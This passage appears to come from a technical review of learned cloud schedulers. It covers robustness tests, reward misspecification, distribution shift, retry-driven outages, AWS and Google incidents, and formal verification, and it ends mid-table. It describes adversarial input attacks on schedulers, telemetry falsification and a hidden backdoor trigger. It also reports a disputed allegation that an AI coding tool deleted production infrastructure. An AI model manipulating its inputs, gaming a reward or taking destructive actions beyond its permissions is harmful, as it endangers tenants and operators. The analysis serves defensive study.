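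The 3.0% and 21% figures come from different set-ups with different comparators, so the first doesn't refute the second. The re-evaluated policy may also have had less training. Khilji and colleagues ran 10,000 epochs, which they call the full budget of the released code, whereas Mao and colleagues report at least 50,000 iterations for all their experiments. If an epoch equals an iteration, the new policy had at most a fifth of the original training. Outsiders can reproduce only the smaller result, so they have to take the 21% on trust.

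The re-evaluation also included a baseline that was meant to be stronger, which runs the job with the least remaining work first. Decima beat it in all four conditions, and by more than it beat the simpler baseline. Under delay, Decima led the new baseline by about 1.8 million time units and the simpler one by 716,000. The new baseline was therefore the weaker of the two in these tests, so beating it adds little support for Decima. Mao and colleagues had seen a similar rule do badly on their cluster because it gave the shortest job more executors than the job could use efficiently.

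Decima's result also depends on the size of the delay. At the main setting, it was 24% to 40% faster than the bundled comparator in all 30 runs. At a quarter of that setting, the comparator was faster in 24 of 30 runs, by 13,305 time units on average, which is unlikely to be chance. Khilji and colleagues, who had promised in advance to report any such reversal, checked the code that generates the delays and found no rounding error.

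Decima's lead with heavier-tailed jobs is also fragile. Decima won only 16 of the 30 runs, and a few very large wins account for most of its average lead.

### Different decisions, similar averages

The gradient attack changed DeepRM's preferred action in 69.8% of the states examined, but DeepRM's lead over Tetris* in average slowdown fell only from 24.5 to 23.6. Tetris* received true data throughout, so the change comes entirely from DeepRM, whose average slowdown rose by 0.9, or about 2.5%, from 36.5. That increase could be due to chance. The other two systems showed the same pattern. The probability of Decima's target action fell from 0.341 to 0.279, and the attack changed the Rossi autoscaler's decision in 20.9% of steps but raised its cost by only 5.2 units.

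Perhaps many of the available actions are about equally good. Khilji and colleagues tested this by training versions of DeepRM that could choose among fewer waiting jobs. With three jobs instead of ten, the attack did not do measurably more damage. With only one, the policy never became competent enough to test. They concluded that their results don't support this explanation and that the cause remains unknown.

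The experiment may have missed a simpler case where a changed decision has no effect. DeepRM can start several jobs before simulated time moves forward. If jobs A and B both fit, starting them in either order has the same result, but an attack that swaps the order still counts as changing a decision. This is true with three visible jobs or ten. A better measure would count how often the attack changes the set of jobs that start in a time step.

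The attack was also fairly weak. It took one gradient step per observation and tried to change the decision, whether or not the change would do lasting harm. A stronger attacker could recalculate the gradient many times, as in the attack on O-RAN radio scheduling, and could wait until a bad decision would have lasting effects, such as when a large job is about to block the cluster. It could also search for changes that increase total delay over the next hour. None of the nine tests covers an attacker like this.

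One result suggests that the size of the changes matters. When the researchers raised the limit on each change from 0.05 to 0.2, DeepRM's simulation never finished. They had classed this setting as severe and left it out of the main results. The cause could be a fault in the simulator, but the run would also never end if the policy stopped launching jobs. For an operator, that would be worse than any of the slowdowns in the table.

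The altered inputs don't correspond closely to anything a tenant could do, either. DeepRM receives job descriptions as grids, and a tenant who declares a longer job fills more cells of the grid. The attack instead changes many cells slightly, which would require access to the data channel. A tenant who lied about a job would probably change fewer cells by much larger amounts, and the test gives little indication of the effect.

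More importantly for a shared cloud, the average can stay the same while some tenants gain and others lose. Suppose 100 jobs each have a slowdown of 36.5, and an attacker reduces the slowdown of one job to 1. If the other 99 jobs share the lost time equally, each one's slowdown rises by about 0.36 and the average stays at 36.5. A rise of 0.9 in the average could also fall entirely on one victim, whose slowdown would go from 36.5 to 126.5.

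Job owners who split their stages so that Decima would favor their jobs wanted this kind of private gain, which a test that reports only averages could miss. Averages can also hide unequal treatment when there is no attacker, as with the long jobs that DeepRM holds back. To detect private gains, a test would have to give one tenant its own goal and report results separately for that tenant and each of the others.

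### A reward that hardly counts reconfigurations

The version of the Rossi autoscaler that Khilji and colleagues tested had a cost function with weights of 0.90 for missing the service-level target, 0.09 for using resources and 0.01 for reconfiguring. If each missed target and each reconfiguration incurs its full penalty, avoiding one missed target is worth up to 90 reconfigurations.

Without any perturbation, the reinforcement-learning scheduler made about 1,500 configuration changes per test window, compared with 56 for the bundled threshold rule. The 1,444 extra changes add about 14 units to the cost when each change has a weight of 0.01, and about 433 when the weight is 0.30. When Khilji and colleagues raised the weight to 0.30, the threshold rule's lead grew from 99 to 487 units. The threshold rule was already ahead before that increase, and no other weight they tried reversed a result.

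This is reward misspecification, in which the training score omits or undervalues something the operator cares about. Here it undervalues the brief interruptions that some reconfigurations cause. With 1,500 changes per window, there could be many interruptions, and an operator who monitored only the total cost would hardly notice them.

Raising the weight on reconfigurations would help, but with any fixed set of weights the controller can still reduce one harm by increasing another. Khilji and colleagues argue that a service-level objective is a condition the system must meet, so it doesn't belong in a weighted sum. They suggest treating it as a hard constraint and reporting missed targets, reconfigurations, overloads and the slowest response times separately. But during a sudden surge there may be no action that satisfies the constraint, and the operator must still decide what the controller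 should give up.

An attacker could also exploit the low weight by making demand hover around a point where the controller's decision changes. This could cause frequent reconfigurations, and the low weight would do little to train the controller to avoid them. The attack would resemble the Yo-Yo attack on ordinary autoscalers, but with smaller changes in traffic. Khilji and colleagues didn't test it, corrupted rewards or interference between tenants.

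Their simulators don't model contention for shared hardware, very short bursts of traffic or random scheduling delays. They argue that comparing two controllers on the same workload is still valid, which is true for the simulated workload. But contention could affect one controller more than the other, as delay did, so the ranking might change on a real cluster.

### When traffic differs from the training data

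A learned policy can also fail because conditions have changed since training, a problem known as distribution shift. The original work on Decima includes a clear example. Mao and colleagues tested policies on a simulated cluster where a new job arrived every 45 seconds on average:

| Scheduler | Average completion time |
|---|---|
| Decima, trained at the same arrival rate | 65.4 s |
| Decima, trained on a mixture of rates and told the current one | 76.6 s |
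| Decima, trained on a mixture of rates | 82.3 s |
| Best hand-written rule | 91.2 s |
| Decima, trained with a job every 75 s | 104.8 s |

Decima went from 28% faster than the best rule to 15% slower when it was trained on the wrong arrival rate. Training on a mixture of rates restored its lead, but the lead was less than half as large as before. Policies trained on smaller clusters or fewer jobs lost less performance. One trained with a fifteenth of the jobs took about 8% longer than a policy trained at full scale, and one trained with a tenth of the executors took about 3% longer.

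The pattern of job arrivals matters as well as their rate. Decima also starved large jobs when Mao and colleagues trained it on batches of jobs that arrived all at once and then tested it on a continuous stream. Above 65% load, the batch-trained policy did worse than the tuned rule.

A tenant could in principle cause such a shift. To raise the arrival rate from one job every 75 seconds to one every 45, an attacker would have to submit a job about every 112 seconds, making up 40% of all jobs. These jobs could all be legitimate and paid for. That would be expensive on a large cluster but might be feasible on a small one.

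The most direct evidence on autoscalers comes from *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026). They trained six reinforcement-learning algorithms on traffic that wandered at random between 30 and 250 requests a minute, then tested them on that pattern and five others without retraining. They compared the algorithms with the basic Kubernetes formula, set to a target of 70% processor use. They trained each algorithm five times from different random starting points, and each test simulated an hour with a decision every 15 seconds.

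PPO and SAC, two widely used algorithms, were among the better learned controllers. DDPG, another of the six, failed in every training run. The table shows their results on the two hardest patterns:

| Controller | Violations, random bursts | Cost compared with Kubernetes rule | Violations, one sudden spike | Cost compared with Kubernetes rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes rule | 30.0 | – | 15.0 | – |
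| PPO | 13.7 | 24% higher | 19.1 | 43% higher |
| SAC | 8.1 | 48% higher | 18.9 | 86% higher |
| DDPG | 125.0 | 56% lower | 300.0 | 48% lower |

On random bursts, PPO had 54% fewer violations than the rule at 24% higher cost, which could be worthwhile if slow responses drive customers away. On the sudden spike, the rule had fewer violations and cost less. The abstract claims an advantage for the best learned controllers on both patterns, but the results support it only for bursts. The spike results varied so much between training runs that they don't prove the rule better either. On steady, periodic and gradually rising traffic, the rule had no violations, and PPO also had none but cost more.

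The absolute numbers may be unreliable. Zhang and colleagues define a violation as a decision step that misses the target, so a 240-step run can have at most 240 violations, yet some of DDPG's counts exceed that, reaching 989. The baseline rule also seems simpler than the real Kubernetes autoscaler, because its published formula has no five-minute wait before removing copies. With that wait, the rule might have kept spare copies between bursts, which would have reduced its violations and raised its cost. PPO's advantage on bursts might then have been smaller.

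DDPG settled on a single copy of the service and kept it regardless of traffic. The reward doesn't explain this, because it subtracted 1 for a violation and only 0.01 per step for an extra copy, so running an extra copy for up to 100 steps would have been worthwhile to prevent one violation. Zhang and colleagues blame the way the algorithm expresses its actions. It outputs a number between −1 and 1, and the software converts ranges of that number into adding or removing copies. A small change in the number usually has no effect, so the algorithm gets little information about which way to adjust. They say training may also have been too short. DDPG was the worst controller in the study but had the lowest bill, so an operator who compared only bills would have chosen it.

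Liu, Chen and Zhao (2021), in *Towards A Robust Meta-Reinforcement Learning-Based Scheduling Framework for Time Critical Tasks*, measured how much schedulers deteriorate immediately after the workload grows. This study from the University of Amsterdam used synthetic jobs and a month of logs from Euro-Argo, a service that distributes ocean measurements. Its measure is

deviation = |slowdown after − slowdown before| ÷ slowdown before

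Ordinary learned schedulers deviated by 50% to more than 250% as the workload increased. A deviation of 250% would raise an average slowdown from 2 to 7. In this study, a job missed its deadline at a slowdown above 3 and its hard deadline above 5, so an average job would have gone from being on time to missing its hard deadline.

Liu and colleagues proposed meta-learning, which trains a policy on many different environments so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. After training on 1,920 environments, their scheduler kept its deviation below 50%. Under heavy synthetic workloads, it missed 5.2% of deadlines, while four ordinary learned schedulers missed 15.3% to 33.2%. On the Euro-Argo data, it needed 1,210 to 4,366 rounds of retraining to settle after a change, compared with 5,477 to 22,754 for the others.

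The published results include no comparison with a hand-written rule, so they show that meta-learning improved a learned scheduler but not that the result is better than shortest-job-first. For the ordinary schedulers, Liu and colleagues report deviations of 50% to over 250% in the results section but 200% to 1,000% in the discussion. The direction of the effect is credible, but its exact size isn't. A scheduler that adapts quickly to genuine workload changes may adapt just as quickly to a workload designed to mislead it.

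### When workflows have a different shape

*On the Role of DAG topology in Energy-Aware Cloud Scheduling* (Hattay, Ngole Mboula and colleagues, 2026) examines how schedulers that use graph neural networks, as Decima does, perform when the shape of a workflow's dependencies changes. It measures that shape by dividing the workflow's total work by the work on its longest chain of dependent tasks. Ten one-minute tasks give a value of 1 if they must run one after another and 10 if they can all run at once.

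One study trained one policy on wide workflows, which have many parallel tasks, and another on long chains of tasks, then tested each on both shapes. It repeated this with four kinds of simulated cluster, which differed in whether machines varied in speed, power use or both. Training gave equal weight to reducing completion time and energy use.

According to the abstract, such schedulers "fail" outside their training conditions, but the measured differences are small. The largest difference in completion time was on machines with equal power use but different speeds. The policy trained on wide workflows took 3.62 time units on long chains there, 4% longer than the 3.48 taken by the policy trained on chains. On clusters where faster machines were also more efficient, the policy trained on wide workflows did better even on chains, taking 4.05 time units against 4.07 and using less energy.

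Hattay and colleagues found a more consistent difference between the policies when fast machines used a lot of power. The policy trained on chains finished sooner on both workflow shapes, while the one trained on wide workflows used less energy. So the training examples can change how a scheduler trades speed against energy, even when the reward stays the same. Hattay and colleagues say that training on chains exposes a policy to more situations where it can save energy, but that doesn't fit this result well, because the policy trained on wide workflows was the one that saved energy.

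Their test was also mild. Only one workflow ran at a time, and the cluster always had room for every ready task, so jobs never competed for a machine. The results table included no hand-written rule for comparison. The researchers mention an earlier comparison of theirs in which a learned scheduler did worse than basic rules on some combinations of workflow and machines. That is closer to evidence of failure, and it suggests that operators should look at results for each kind of workflow separately.

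Two other designs from 2026 try to limit the damage from unfamiliar conditions by restricting the learned part. *Learning to Score*, which tunes the weights of an existing scheduler, withholds some information about the cluster from the policy so it can't learn details that won't apply elsewhere. In a laboratory test, it improved performance by 33% over fixed weights but by only 12% over the best baseline, so here too the choice of baseline accounts for much of the apparent gain.

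*TFR-GNN* (2026) builds the baseline into the scheduler. It starts from HEFT, a standard rule that ranks tasks by the work remaining after them and assigns each to the machine that would finish it soonest. When no machines have failed, a gate switches off the failure-handling mechanisms, and the scheduler makes the same decisions as HEFT. The evidence for its performance so far comes only from simulation. If the gate relies on telemetry, an intruder could also switch the learned behaviour back on by reporting false failures.

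## How bad scheduling decisions become service outages

The stress tests measured the harm from a wrong decision as extra cost or delay. In a running service, the harm can be greater because users and client programs react to the delay, often by resending their requests. This adds traffic to a service that already has too little capacity.

### From lost capacity to a growing queue

Suppose requests reach a service at an average rate of λ per second and the service can process μ per second. The simplest model in queueing theory gives the average time from a request's arrival to its answer:

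T = 1 / (μ − λ)

If ten copies of the service each handle ten requests a second, the capacity μ is 100 requests a second. When 80 requests arrive each second, the average response takes 1/20 of a second, or 50 milliseconds. The table shows what happens if an autoscaler reduces capacity while demand stays at 80 requests a second, with the last column calculated from the same model.

| Capacity (requests per second) | Average response time | Requests that take over one second |
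|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 ms | About 1 in 500 million |
| 90 | 100 ms | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 82 | 500 ms | 13.5% |
| 80 | Grows without limit | Eventually almost all |

Removing one copy of the service adds 50 milliseconds of delay, which most users wouldn't notice, but removing a second leaves no spare capacity, and the queue grows without limit. An autoscaler that has rarely run a service close to full load might treat the second removal as no riskier than the first.

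The model treats the whole service as one fast server with a single queue of unlimited length. It assumes requests arrive randomly and independently, and processing times vary randomly around an average, following an exponential distribution. The server takes requests in order of arrival, users never give up or retry, and the arrival and processing rates stay constant long enough for the queue to settle. Ten real copies that each need 100 milliseconds per request could never average a 50-millisecond response time, and bursts of traffic would make delays longer than the formula predicts. The formula is useful mainly for showing the shape of the curve.

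A brief scheduling mistake can also leave a backlog. If 80 requests arrive per second and capacity drops to 70 per second for one minute, 600 requests pile up. The service clears them in 30 seconds if capacity returns to 100, but needs five minutes if it returns only to 82. This calculation assumes that users wait without resending their requests.

### Retries and metastable failure

Most client programs stop waiting after a set time, called a timeout, and send the request again. Suppose the timeout is one second, the service can process 82 requests a second, and clients send 80 new ones a second. About 11 of every 80 requests time out, and the retries raise the load to about 91 requests a second, more than the service can process. The queue that was slow but stable in the table now grows without limit. At a capacity of 90, clients would send only about one retry every five minutes.

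Retries waste capacity because the server often doesn't know that a client has given up, so it processes both the original request and the copy. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a server that can process 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. Clients retry every four steps until they get an answer. If 20 requests stay unanswered, they produce five retries per step, which uses up the spare capacity.

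The simulated server recovered from a small surge in demand. After a larger one, the backlog kept growing even when demand returned to 30. Retries filled the queue, and the server spent much of its time answering requests it had already answered. New requests waited long enough to cause more retries.

In a metastable failure, a temporary shock starts an overload that continues after the shock has ended. Bronson and colleagues introduced the term in 2021. A 2022 survey by Huang and colleagues, as summarised in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), covered 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations and attributed at least four of 15 major AWS outages in a decade to this cause. In one example, a service that could nominally handle 300 requests a second received 280. Once every request timed out and was retried, the load rose to 560. As long as every request was being retried, operators would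 have had to cut the original requests below 150 a second to bring the total within capacity.

*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes a simulated server whose queue was still full 600 seconds after demand had dropped. It calls metastability a rare source of failure but a surprisingly common one in widely reported outages. This could be because a failure that doesn't end by itself is more likely to last long enough to make the news.

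An overload can also persist without retries. In an outage at the messaging company Slack in February 2022, a cache stopped answering many of the queries it normally handled, so they went to the database. The overloaded database then couldn't supply the data needed to refill the cache.

Operators usually respond to overload by turning away some requests. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that changing the order of work can be better. In their model, the server could keep retries in a separate queue and process original requests first. Clients could also wait longer after each failed attempt (exponential backoff). This eventually gives the server time to catch up, but it makes some users wait longer.

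Metastability also makes a brief attack on a scheduler more dangerous. An attacker who falsifies telemetry would only have to keep a service short of capacity until retries sustained the overload. Correcting the telemetry after that point would not end the overload. A simulator that doesn't model how demand responds to delay can't reproduce a retry storm, so a scheduler could pass every test in it and still cause one in production.

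### Repeated moves and starved tenants

Moving copies too often can reduce a service's capacity even if the scheduler removes none of them. If each move makes a copy unavailable for 30 seconds and each of the ten copies moves once every five minutes, the service loses a tenth of its capacity on average. If each copy moves every two and a half minutes, the loss is a fifth, and the example service can handle only 80 requests a second. The Rossi autoscaler's 1,500 changes per test window would therefore matter more than its cost function implied in a service where changes cause long interruptions.

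Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe a real case of this at a commercial gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A cluster manager was meant to keep a minimum number of workers active, and it treated a worker as crashed if it missed a regular "heartbeat" message. After some workers did crash, the others became so busy that they missed heartbeats too. The manager put them to sleep and woke replacements, but workers went to sleep almost at once and took longer to wake. This left the remaining workers even busier, so they missed more heartbeats. The cycle continued even after the crashed workers had recovered.

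The researchers' replacement design delays each sleep command until the new workers are ready. The delay must exceed the waking time plus the heartbeat timeout, so if waking takes 60 seconds and the timeout is 10 seconds, the manager must wait more than 70 seconds. They proved that this design recovers, assuming for simplicity that workers stop being overloaded as soon as enough of them are active. A real backlog would take time to clear, so an operator would probably want a longer delay.

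In one reported incident, an air-conditioning failure caused a processor to overheat, and a thermal manager put the machine to sleep. A load balancer, which divides requests among machines, treated the sleeping machine as idle and sent it more work, which kept it overheating. The load balancer had an accurate reading of the machine's low activity but no information about its temperature. A learned policy could make the same error if its observations left out temperature.

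Starvation is harder to detect because most of the cluster keeps working. If a scheduler always interrupts long jobs to run short ones, and short jobs take up 90% of a machine's time, a 10-second job takes about 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 100 seconds to finish. At 99%, it takes about 1,000 seconds, and at 100% it may never finish. If the starved jobs start new copies of one tenant's service, that tenant can end up with eight copies when it needs ten. Its queue then grows without limit, while the services of 99 similar tenants still respond in 50 milliseconds. A cluster-wide count would show 99% of services working normally.

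### The AWS outage of October 2025

An outage in AWS's Northern Virginia region began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025 and lasted about fourteen and a half hours. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, it started with a fault in the software that manages network addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on.

One program, the DNS Planner, writes plans that assign traffic to load balancers. Three independent copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but then ran into unusual delays. Meanwhile, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan. The first Enactor then overwrote that plan with its own, older one, which the second deleted as part of its routine clean-up. This left the DNS record for DynamoDB's regional address empty, and the automation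 couldn't repair it.

The first Enactor acted on a check that had been correct when made but was now out of date, much as the schedulers in the stress tests acted on ten-second-old telemetry. Engineers restored the address information by 2:25 a.m., after two hours and 37 minutes, but most of the outage was still to come.

AWS launches VMs only on physical servers with an active lease, a temporary record that a management program has to keep renewing. The renewals depended on the DynamoDB database, so leases had been expiring since the start of the outage. When the database came back, the program had so many leases to re-establish that attempts timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse." The overload persisted after the original fault was gone, as in a metastable failure.

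AWS had no established recovery procedure for this situation. After trying several other measures, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and began restarting some of the program's hosts, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease again. New VMs could start, but a backlog of network settings kept many from connecting properly until 10:36 a.m.

That backlog made the health checks for AWS's Network Load Balancer unreliable. The checking system put new VMs into service before their network settings had arrived, so checks alternately failed and passed, and the automation repeatedly removed and restored working equipment. The extra activity overloaded the checking system and delayed its results, which triggered an automatic failover that took more capacity out of service. At 9:36 a.m. engineers disabled the failover, and the available healthy capacity returned to service.

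Other automation made the shortage worse. When health checks failed, it terminated machines used by Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on request, and AWS couldn't easily replace them. Engineers slowed Lambda's background work to let requests with someone waiting for an answer go first. This deliberately delayed some tenants' work, which may be reasonable in an emergency if people choose the priorities.

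AWS disabled the Planner and Enactor worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also announced a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove during a failover, new tests of the lease-recovery process, and throttling based on queue length. The limit and the throttling would help whether the faulty decision came from a hand-written rule or a learned policy.

### The same error in every region

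Cloud providers divide their systems into regions partly so that a fault in one leaves the others working. If each of five regions has an independent 1% chance of failing on a given day, the chance that all five fail that day is one in ten billion. But if all five run the same scheduling policy and a single input makes it fail, the chance that they all fail is the chance that the input reaches all of them.

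Google Cloud had a failure of this kind on 12 June 2025, described in a Google incident report that the booking-software company Ventrata reposted in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). The failure involved Service Control, a program that checks whether each request is authorised and within the customer's quota. Google had added new quota checks on 29 May and released the code region by region. The faulty part didn't run during the release because only a particular kind of policy data triggered it.

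That data arrived at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, with some fields left blank by mistake. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and finished turning off the faulty check within 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In the large us-central1 region, many copies of Service Control restarted together without randomised backoff to spread out their attempts, and they overloaded the database they all needed. Google limited the restarts and sent some traffic to other databases, and the region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover. Some products took longer, and Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) lists the whole incident as lasting seven hours and 27 minutes.

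Google promised to copy such data gradually, leaving time to detect problems, and to let requests through if this kind of check fails. Letting requests through suits a quota check better than a scheduler, because a scheduler can't approve every request for a machine that is already full.

An operator can copy a learned policy's weights, along with any faults in them, to every region in seconds. Releasing the policy one region at a time would expose only the faults that appear during the release. A backdoor could stay hidden until its trigger arrived, and an ordinary fault until a holiday caused unusual demand in every region. Using a different policy in each region might reduce the risk of regions failing together, but the operator would have more policies to test, and those trained in the same faulty simulator could still fail at the same time.

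Gradual release can fail too. In May 2025, a configuration change at Google mistakenly disabled a setting that controlled how its systems reported the state of VMs. Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine (GCE) issue impacting multiple dependent GCP services across zones* (2025) explains that the checks meant to keep the rollout gradual didn't activate. Spot VMs, which Google can stop when it needs their capacity, got stuck while shutting down. The resulting backlog slowed operations on all types of VM in two US regions. At the worst point, the median operation took minutes instead of seconds, and the slowest took hours. Existing VMs kept running. The incident lasted eight hours and 42 minutes, although reversing the change took only 26 minutes.

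### Failover and placement in 2026

Two Google outages in 2026 began with physical faults that automated systems failed to contain. On 20 August, maintenance on fibre-optic cables unexpectedly reduced network capacity in the us-west1 region. Google Cloud (2026) reported that automated rerouting failed to move traffic properly to the remaining links. Congestion led to lost data, throttling and more retries. The outage lasted two hours and 22 minutes. Engineers moved workloads away from the damaged network and returned them in stages once its capacity returned. Google plans to make its checks before maintenance stricter and to improve automatic rerouting.

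On 20 October, a power failure shut down one of the three zones (separate groups of data-centre equipment) in Google's London region, europe-west2. The main disruption lasted six hours and eight minutes (Google Cloud, 2026). Work from the failed zone moved to the other two so suddenly that it filled their available capacity. Kubernetes autoscaling slowed because it relied on other services that were also overloaded or failing.

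A critical job in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, couldn't scale up when it needed to. Google has since changed the job's provisioning so that it no longer depends on autoscaling. Throttling meant to control the overload was also too broad, and it caused errors in about 1% of some requests from customers who weren't assigned to the failed zone.

Bad placement caused a separate failure in Apigee X, which manages companies' programming interfaces. Its database keeps three copies in the region and needs at least two to operate. A scheduling misconfiguration had put two of them in the zone that lost power, and customers saw elevated errors for seven hours and 19 minutes. The arrangement may have looked harmless while all three zones had power. Google has rebalanced the copies and plans to require every database to spread its copies across three zones. A learned scheduler rewarded only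 for efficient packing could create the same risk, and training would not discourage it if no zone ever failed during training.

### Whether a learned scheduler was responsible

None of these AWS or Google reports mentions a learned scheduler. They attribute the outages to ordinary software and configuration faults, physical failures and overload. The reports don't describe the algorithm inside every component, so they can't rule out that a learned model was running somewhere.

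An AWS outage in December 2021 started with a scaling decision. *Amazon web services overwhelmed network outage* (Roth, 2021) quotes AWS's explanation that an automated attempt to scale one service's capacity triggered unexpected behaviour from many clients on its internal network. The resulting congestion kept the operations team from using real-time monitoring. The quoted explanation doesn't attribute the scaling decision to a learned policy.

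The clearest public dispute about AI's role in a cloud outage concerns Kiro, an AI coding tool. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* records a reported 13-hour interruption in December 2025 to AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending. Engineers had allegedly allowed Kiro to make changes, and it reportedly deleted and recreated part of the system. Amazon rejects that account and blames misconfigured access controls. Even if the allegation is true, it is not evidence of how a policy trained to place jobs would behave.

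Operators' outage reports are good evidence of how a control fault spreads, because engineers reconstruct the sequence of events from real systems under load. They are also relevant to faults caused by reinforcement-learning schedulers, since the remaining servers have the same capacity whether a person or a neural network chose to remove one. But the companies write these reports about themselves, and outsiders can rarely check the details.

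The reports can't show how often learned schedulers would cause outages, because that would require knowing how many systems use them, how long they have run and how often they have failed. Public records also leave out most small failures. AWS publishes summaries only for events with broad and significant effects, so a policy that starved one tenant for a week would probably never appear. Its list has 18 events from April 2011 to October 2025.

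Even a record with no outages would be weak evidence that outages are rare while few learned schedulers are in use. If these schedulers had run for a combined ten years without an outage, and outages occur independently at a constant rate, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 a year, or roughly one outage every three years, at the 95% confidence level. An operator could learn more, and sooner, by also recording near misses, such as when a separate limit blocks the scheduler from removing capacity, and comparing how often they occur under the learned scheduler and the existing one.

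## What mathematical verification can prove about a learned scheduler

Formal verification can sometimes prove that a failure is impossible, while an outage record can only suggest that it is rare. Engineers describe a trained policy and its environment mathematically, state what must never happen, and have a program called a solver search for a case where it does. If the solver proves that no such case exists, the result holds for every input the description covers, including inputs that no tester would think to try.

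Kazak, Barrett and colleagues presented Verily in *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* (2019) and believed it was the first verification tool for deep reinforcement learning. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues followed it with whiRL in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (2021), and *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes whiRL 2.0. Researchers tried all three tools on DeepRM.

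### A scheduler as a transition system

A transition system is a set of states together with the steps that can lead from one to another. In whiRL, each state is one possible input to the policy's network. For DeepRM, that is a complete set of grids showing booked capacity and waiting jobs. Three conditions complete the description:

- I(x) is true if the system can start in state x.
- T(x, x′) is true if state x′ can follow state x in one step, after the policy has acted and the environment has responded. Nobody knows which jobs will arrive next, so many states can follow the same one.
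- B(x) is true if x is a bad state. For some properties, engineers instead define G(x), which is true if x is a good state.

A safety property holds if the system never reaches a bad state. For example, a scheduler should never start a job on a machine that lacks room for it. A liveness property holds if the system eventually reaches a good state, for example if every waiting job eventually starts. An operator can observe a safety violation when it happens, but can't confirm a liveness violation just by watching, because a job that has waited a long time might still start.

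Real clusters are too complicated to describe exactly, so engineers often let T include steps that the real cluster can't take, such as any number of jobs arriving at once. As long as T also includes every step the real cluster can take, proving that this more permissive system never reaches a bad state proves the same for the real one. But a violation in the permissive system may depend on a step that could never happen, so someone has to check it.

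### A proof about one neuron

Solvers work best on networks built from weighted sums and ReLU functions, where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a policy observes f free cores, receives a job that requests d cores, and admits the job if

2 · ReLU(f − d) − 1 > 0

To prove that the policy never admits a job larger than f, the solver looks for a case where d is greater than f and the score is positive. If f − d is positive, d can't be greater than f. If f − d is zero or negative, the ReLU gives 0 and the score is −1. Neither case violates the property, so it holds for all values of f and d.

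The policy also refuses a job that fits exactly, since f = d = 4 gives a score of −1. This wastes capacity but doesn't violate the property, which even a policy that refused every job would satisfy.

If the telemetry reports five free cores when only three are free, a job that requests four cores scores 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, so the policy admits it and the machine is one core short. The proof is still correct because f is the reported number of free cores, so the proof covers the policy's observation and not the machine's true state. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) points out that provable guarantees relate to the model and not to the actual system.

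An operator can extend the proof to the true state by limiting the error in the readings. If the telemetry never overstates free capacity by more than e cores, a policy with the score 2 · ReLU(f − e − d) − 1 never admits a job larger than the true free capacity. With e = 2, the policy would refuse the four-core job, but it would also leave two more cores unused whenever the telemetry was accurate. The guarantee would fail if an intruder could report any number of free cores.

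### Bounded model checking and k-induction

Some failures take several decisions to develop. Bounded model checking looks for a violation within k states by asking the solver for values that satisfy

I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ (B(x₁) ∨ … ∨ B(xₖ))

Here ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". The first term requires the run to begin in a possible starting state. The T terms require each state to follow from the one before, and the last term requires at least one state to be bad. whiRL builds this query by joining k copies of the network, one for each decision, and passes the result to a solver called Marabou. Any solution is a counterexample that an engineer can examine. If there is no solution, the system has no violation within k states, but the next state could still be bad.

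To check a liveness property, the solver searches for a run that returns to an earlier state without passing through a good state in between, because the system could repeat that loop forever. Kazak and colleagues give the example of a cloud scheduler that must never starve a job. The search misses runs that never repeat a state, such as one in which the backlog grows by one job at every step.

With k-induction, engineers can rule out safety violations of any length. They first use bounded model checking to confirm that none of the first k states is bad. Then they ask the solver for values that satisfy

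T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ, xₖ₊₁) ∧ ¬B(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬B(xₖ) ∧ B(xₖ₊₁)

The symbol ¬ means "not", so a solution would be k states in a row that aren't bad, followed by a bad one. The query has no I term, so the sequence can begin in any state. If neither query has a solution, the first k states are safe and k safe states in a row always lead to another safe one, so the system never reaches a bad state.

Suppose a machine has room for one waiting job, and w is the number of steps it has waited. The policy always starts the job by w = 2, which resets w to 0. The policy never encountered w = 3 in training and would do nothing there. The bad state is w = 4.

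With k = 1, the second query has a solution, because w = 3 isn't bad and leads to w = 4. The proof therefore fails, even though the system never reaches w = 3. With k = 2, a solution must also include a state that leads to w = 3. Only w = 2 could do so, but the policy starts the job at w = 2, so the query has no solution and the proof succeeds. A larger k often helps, but it makes the query harder to solve.

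Checking one step at a time can give the same result with the help of an invariant, which is a condition that is true at the start and stays true after every step. In this example, w ≤ 2 is an invariant that excludes w = 4. The difficulty is finding a condition strict enough to exclude the bad state but still true of every state the system can reach.

The developers of whiRL 2.0 used k-induction on two systems that aren't schedulers. Pensieve chooses the resolution of streamed video, and Aurora controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. One Aurora proof took seconds with k = 2, and another took about four and a half hours with k = 5. For the scheduler DeepRM, they used bounded checking, invariants and abstraction instead of k-induction. Abstraction replaces a system with a simpler one that is easier to analyse.

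### Four properties of DeepRM

Kazak et al. and Eliyahu et al. checked the same four safety properties on a cluster with 10 units of processor capacity and 10 of memory. A small job needs one unit of each for one time step, and a large job needs the whole cluster for 20 steps.

| Cluster in use | Waiting jobs | Required decision | Result with Verily | Result with whiRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Five small | Start one | Violated | Unclear |
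| 0% | One large | Start it | Proved | Unclear |
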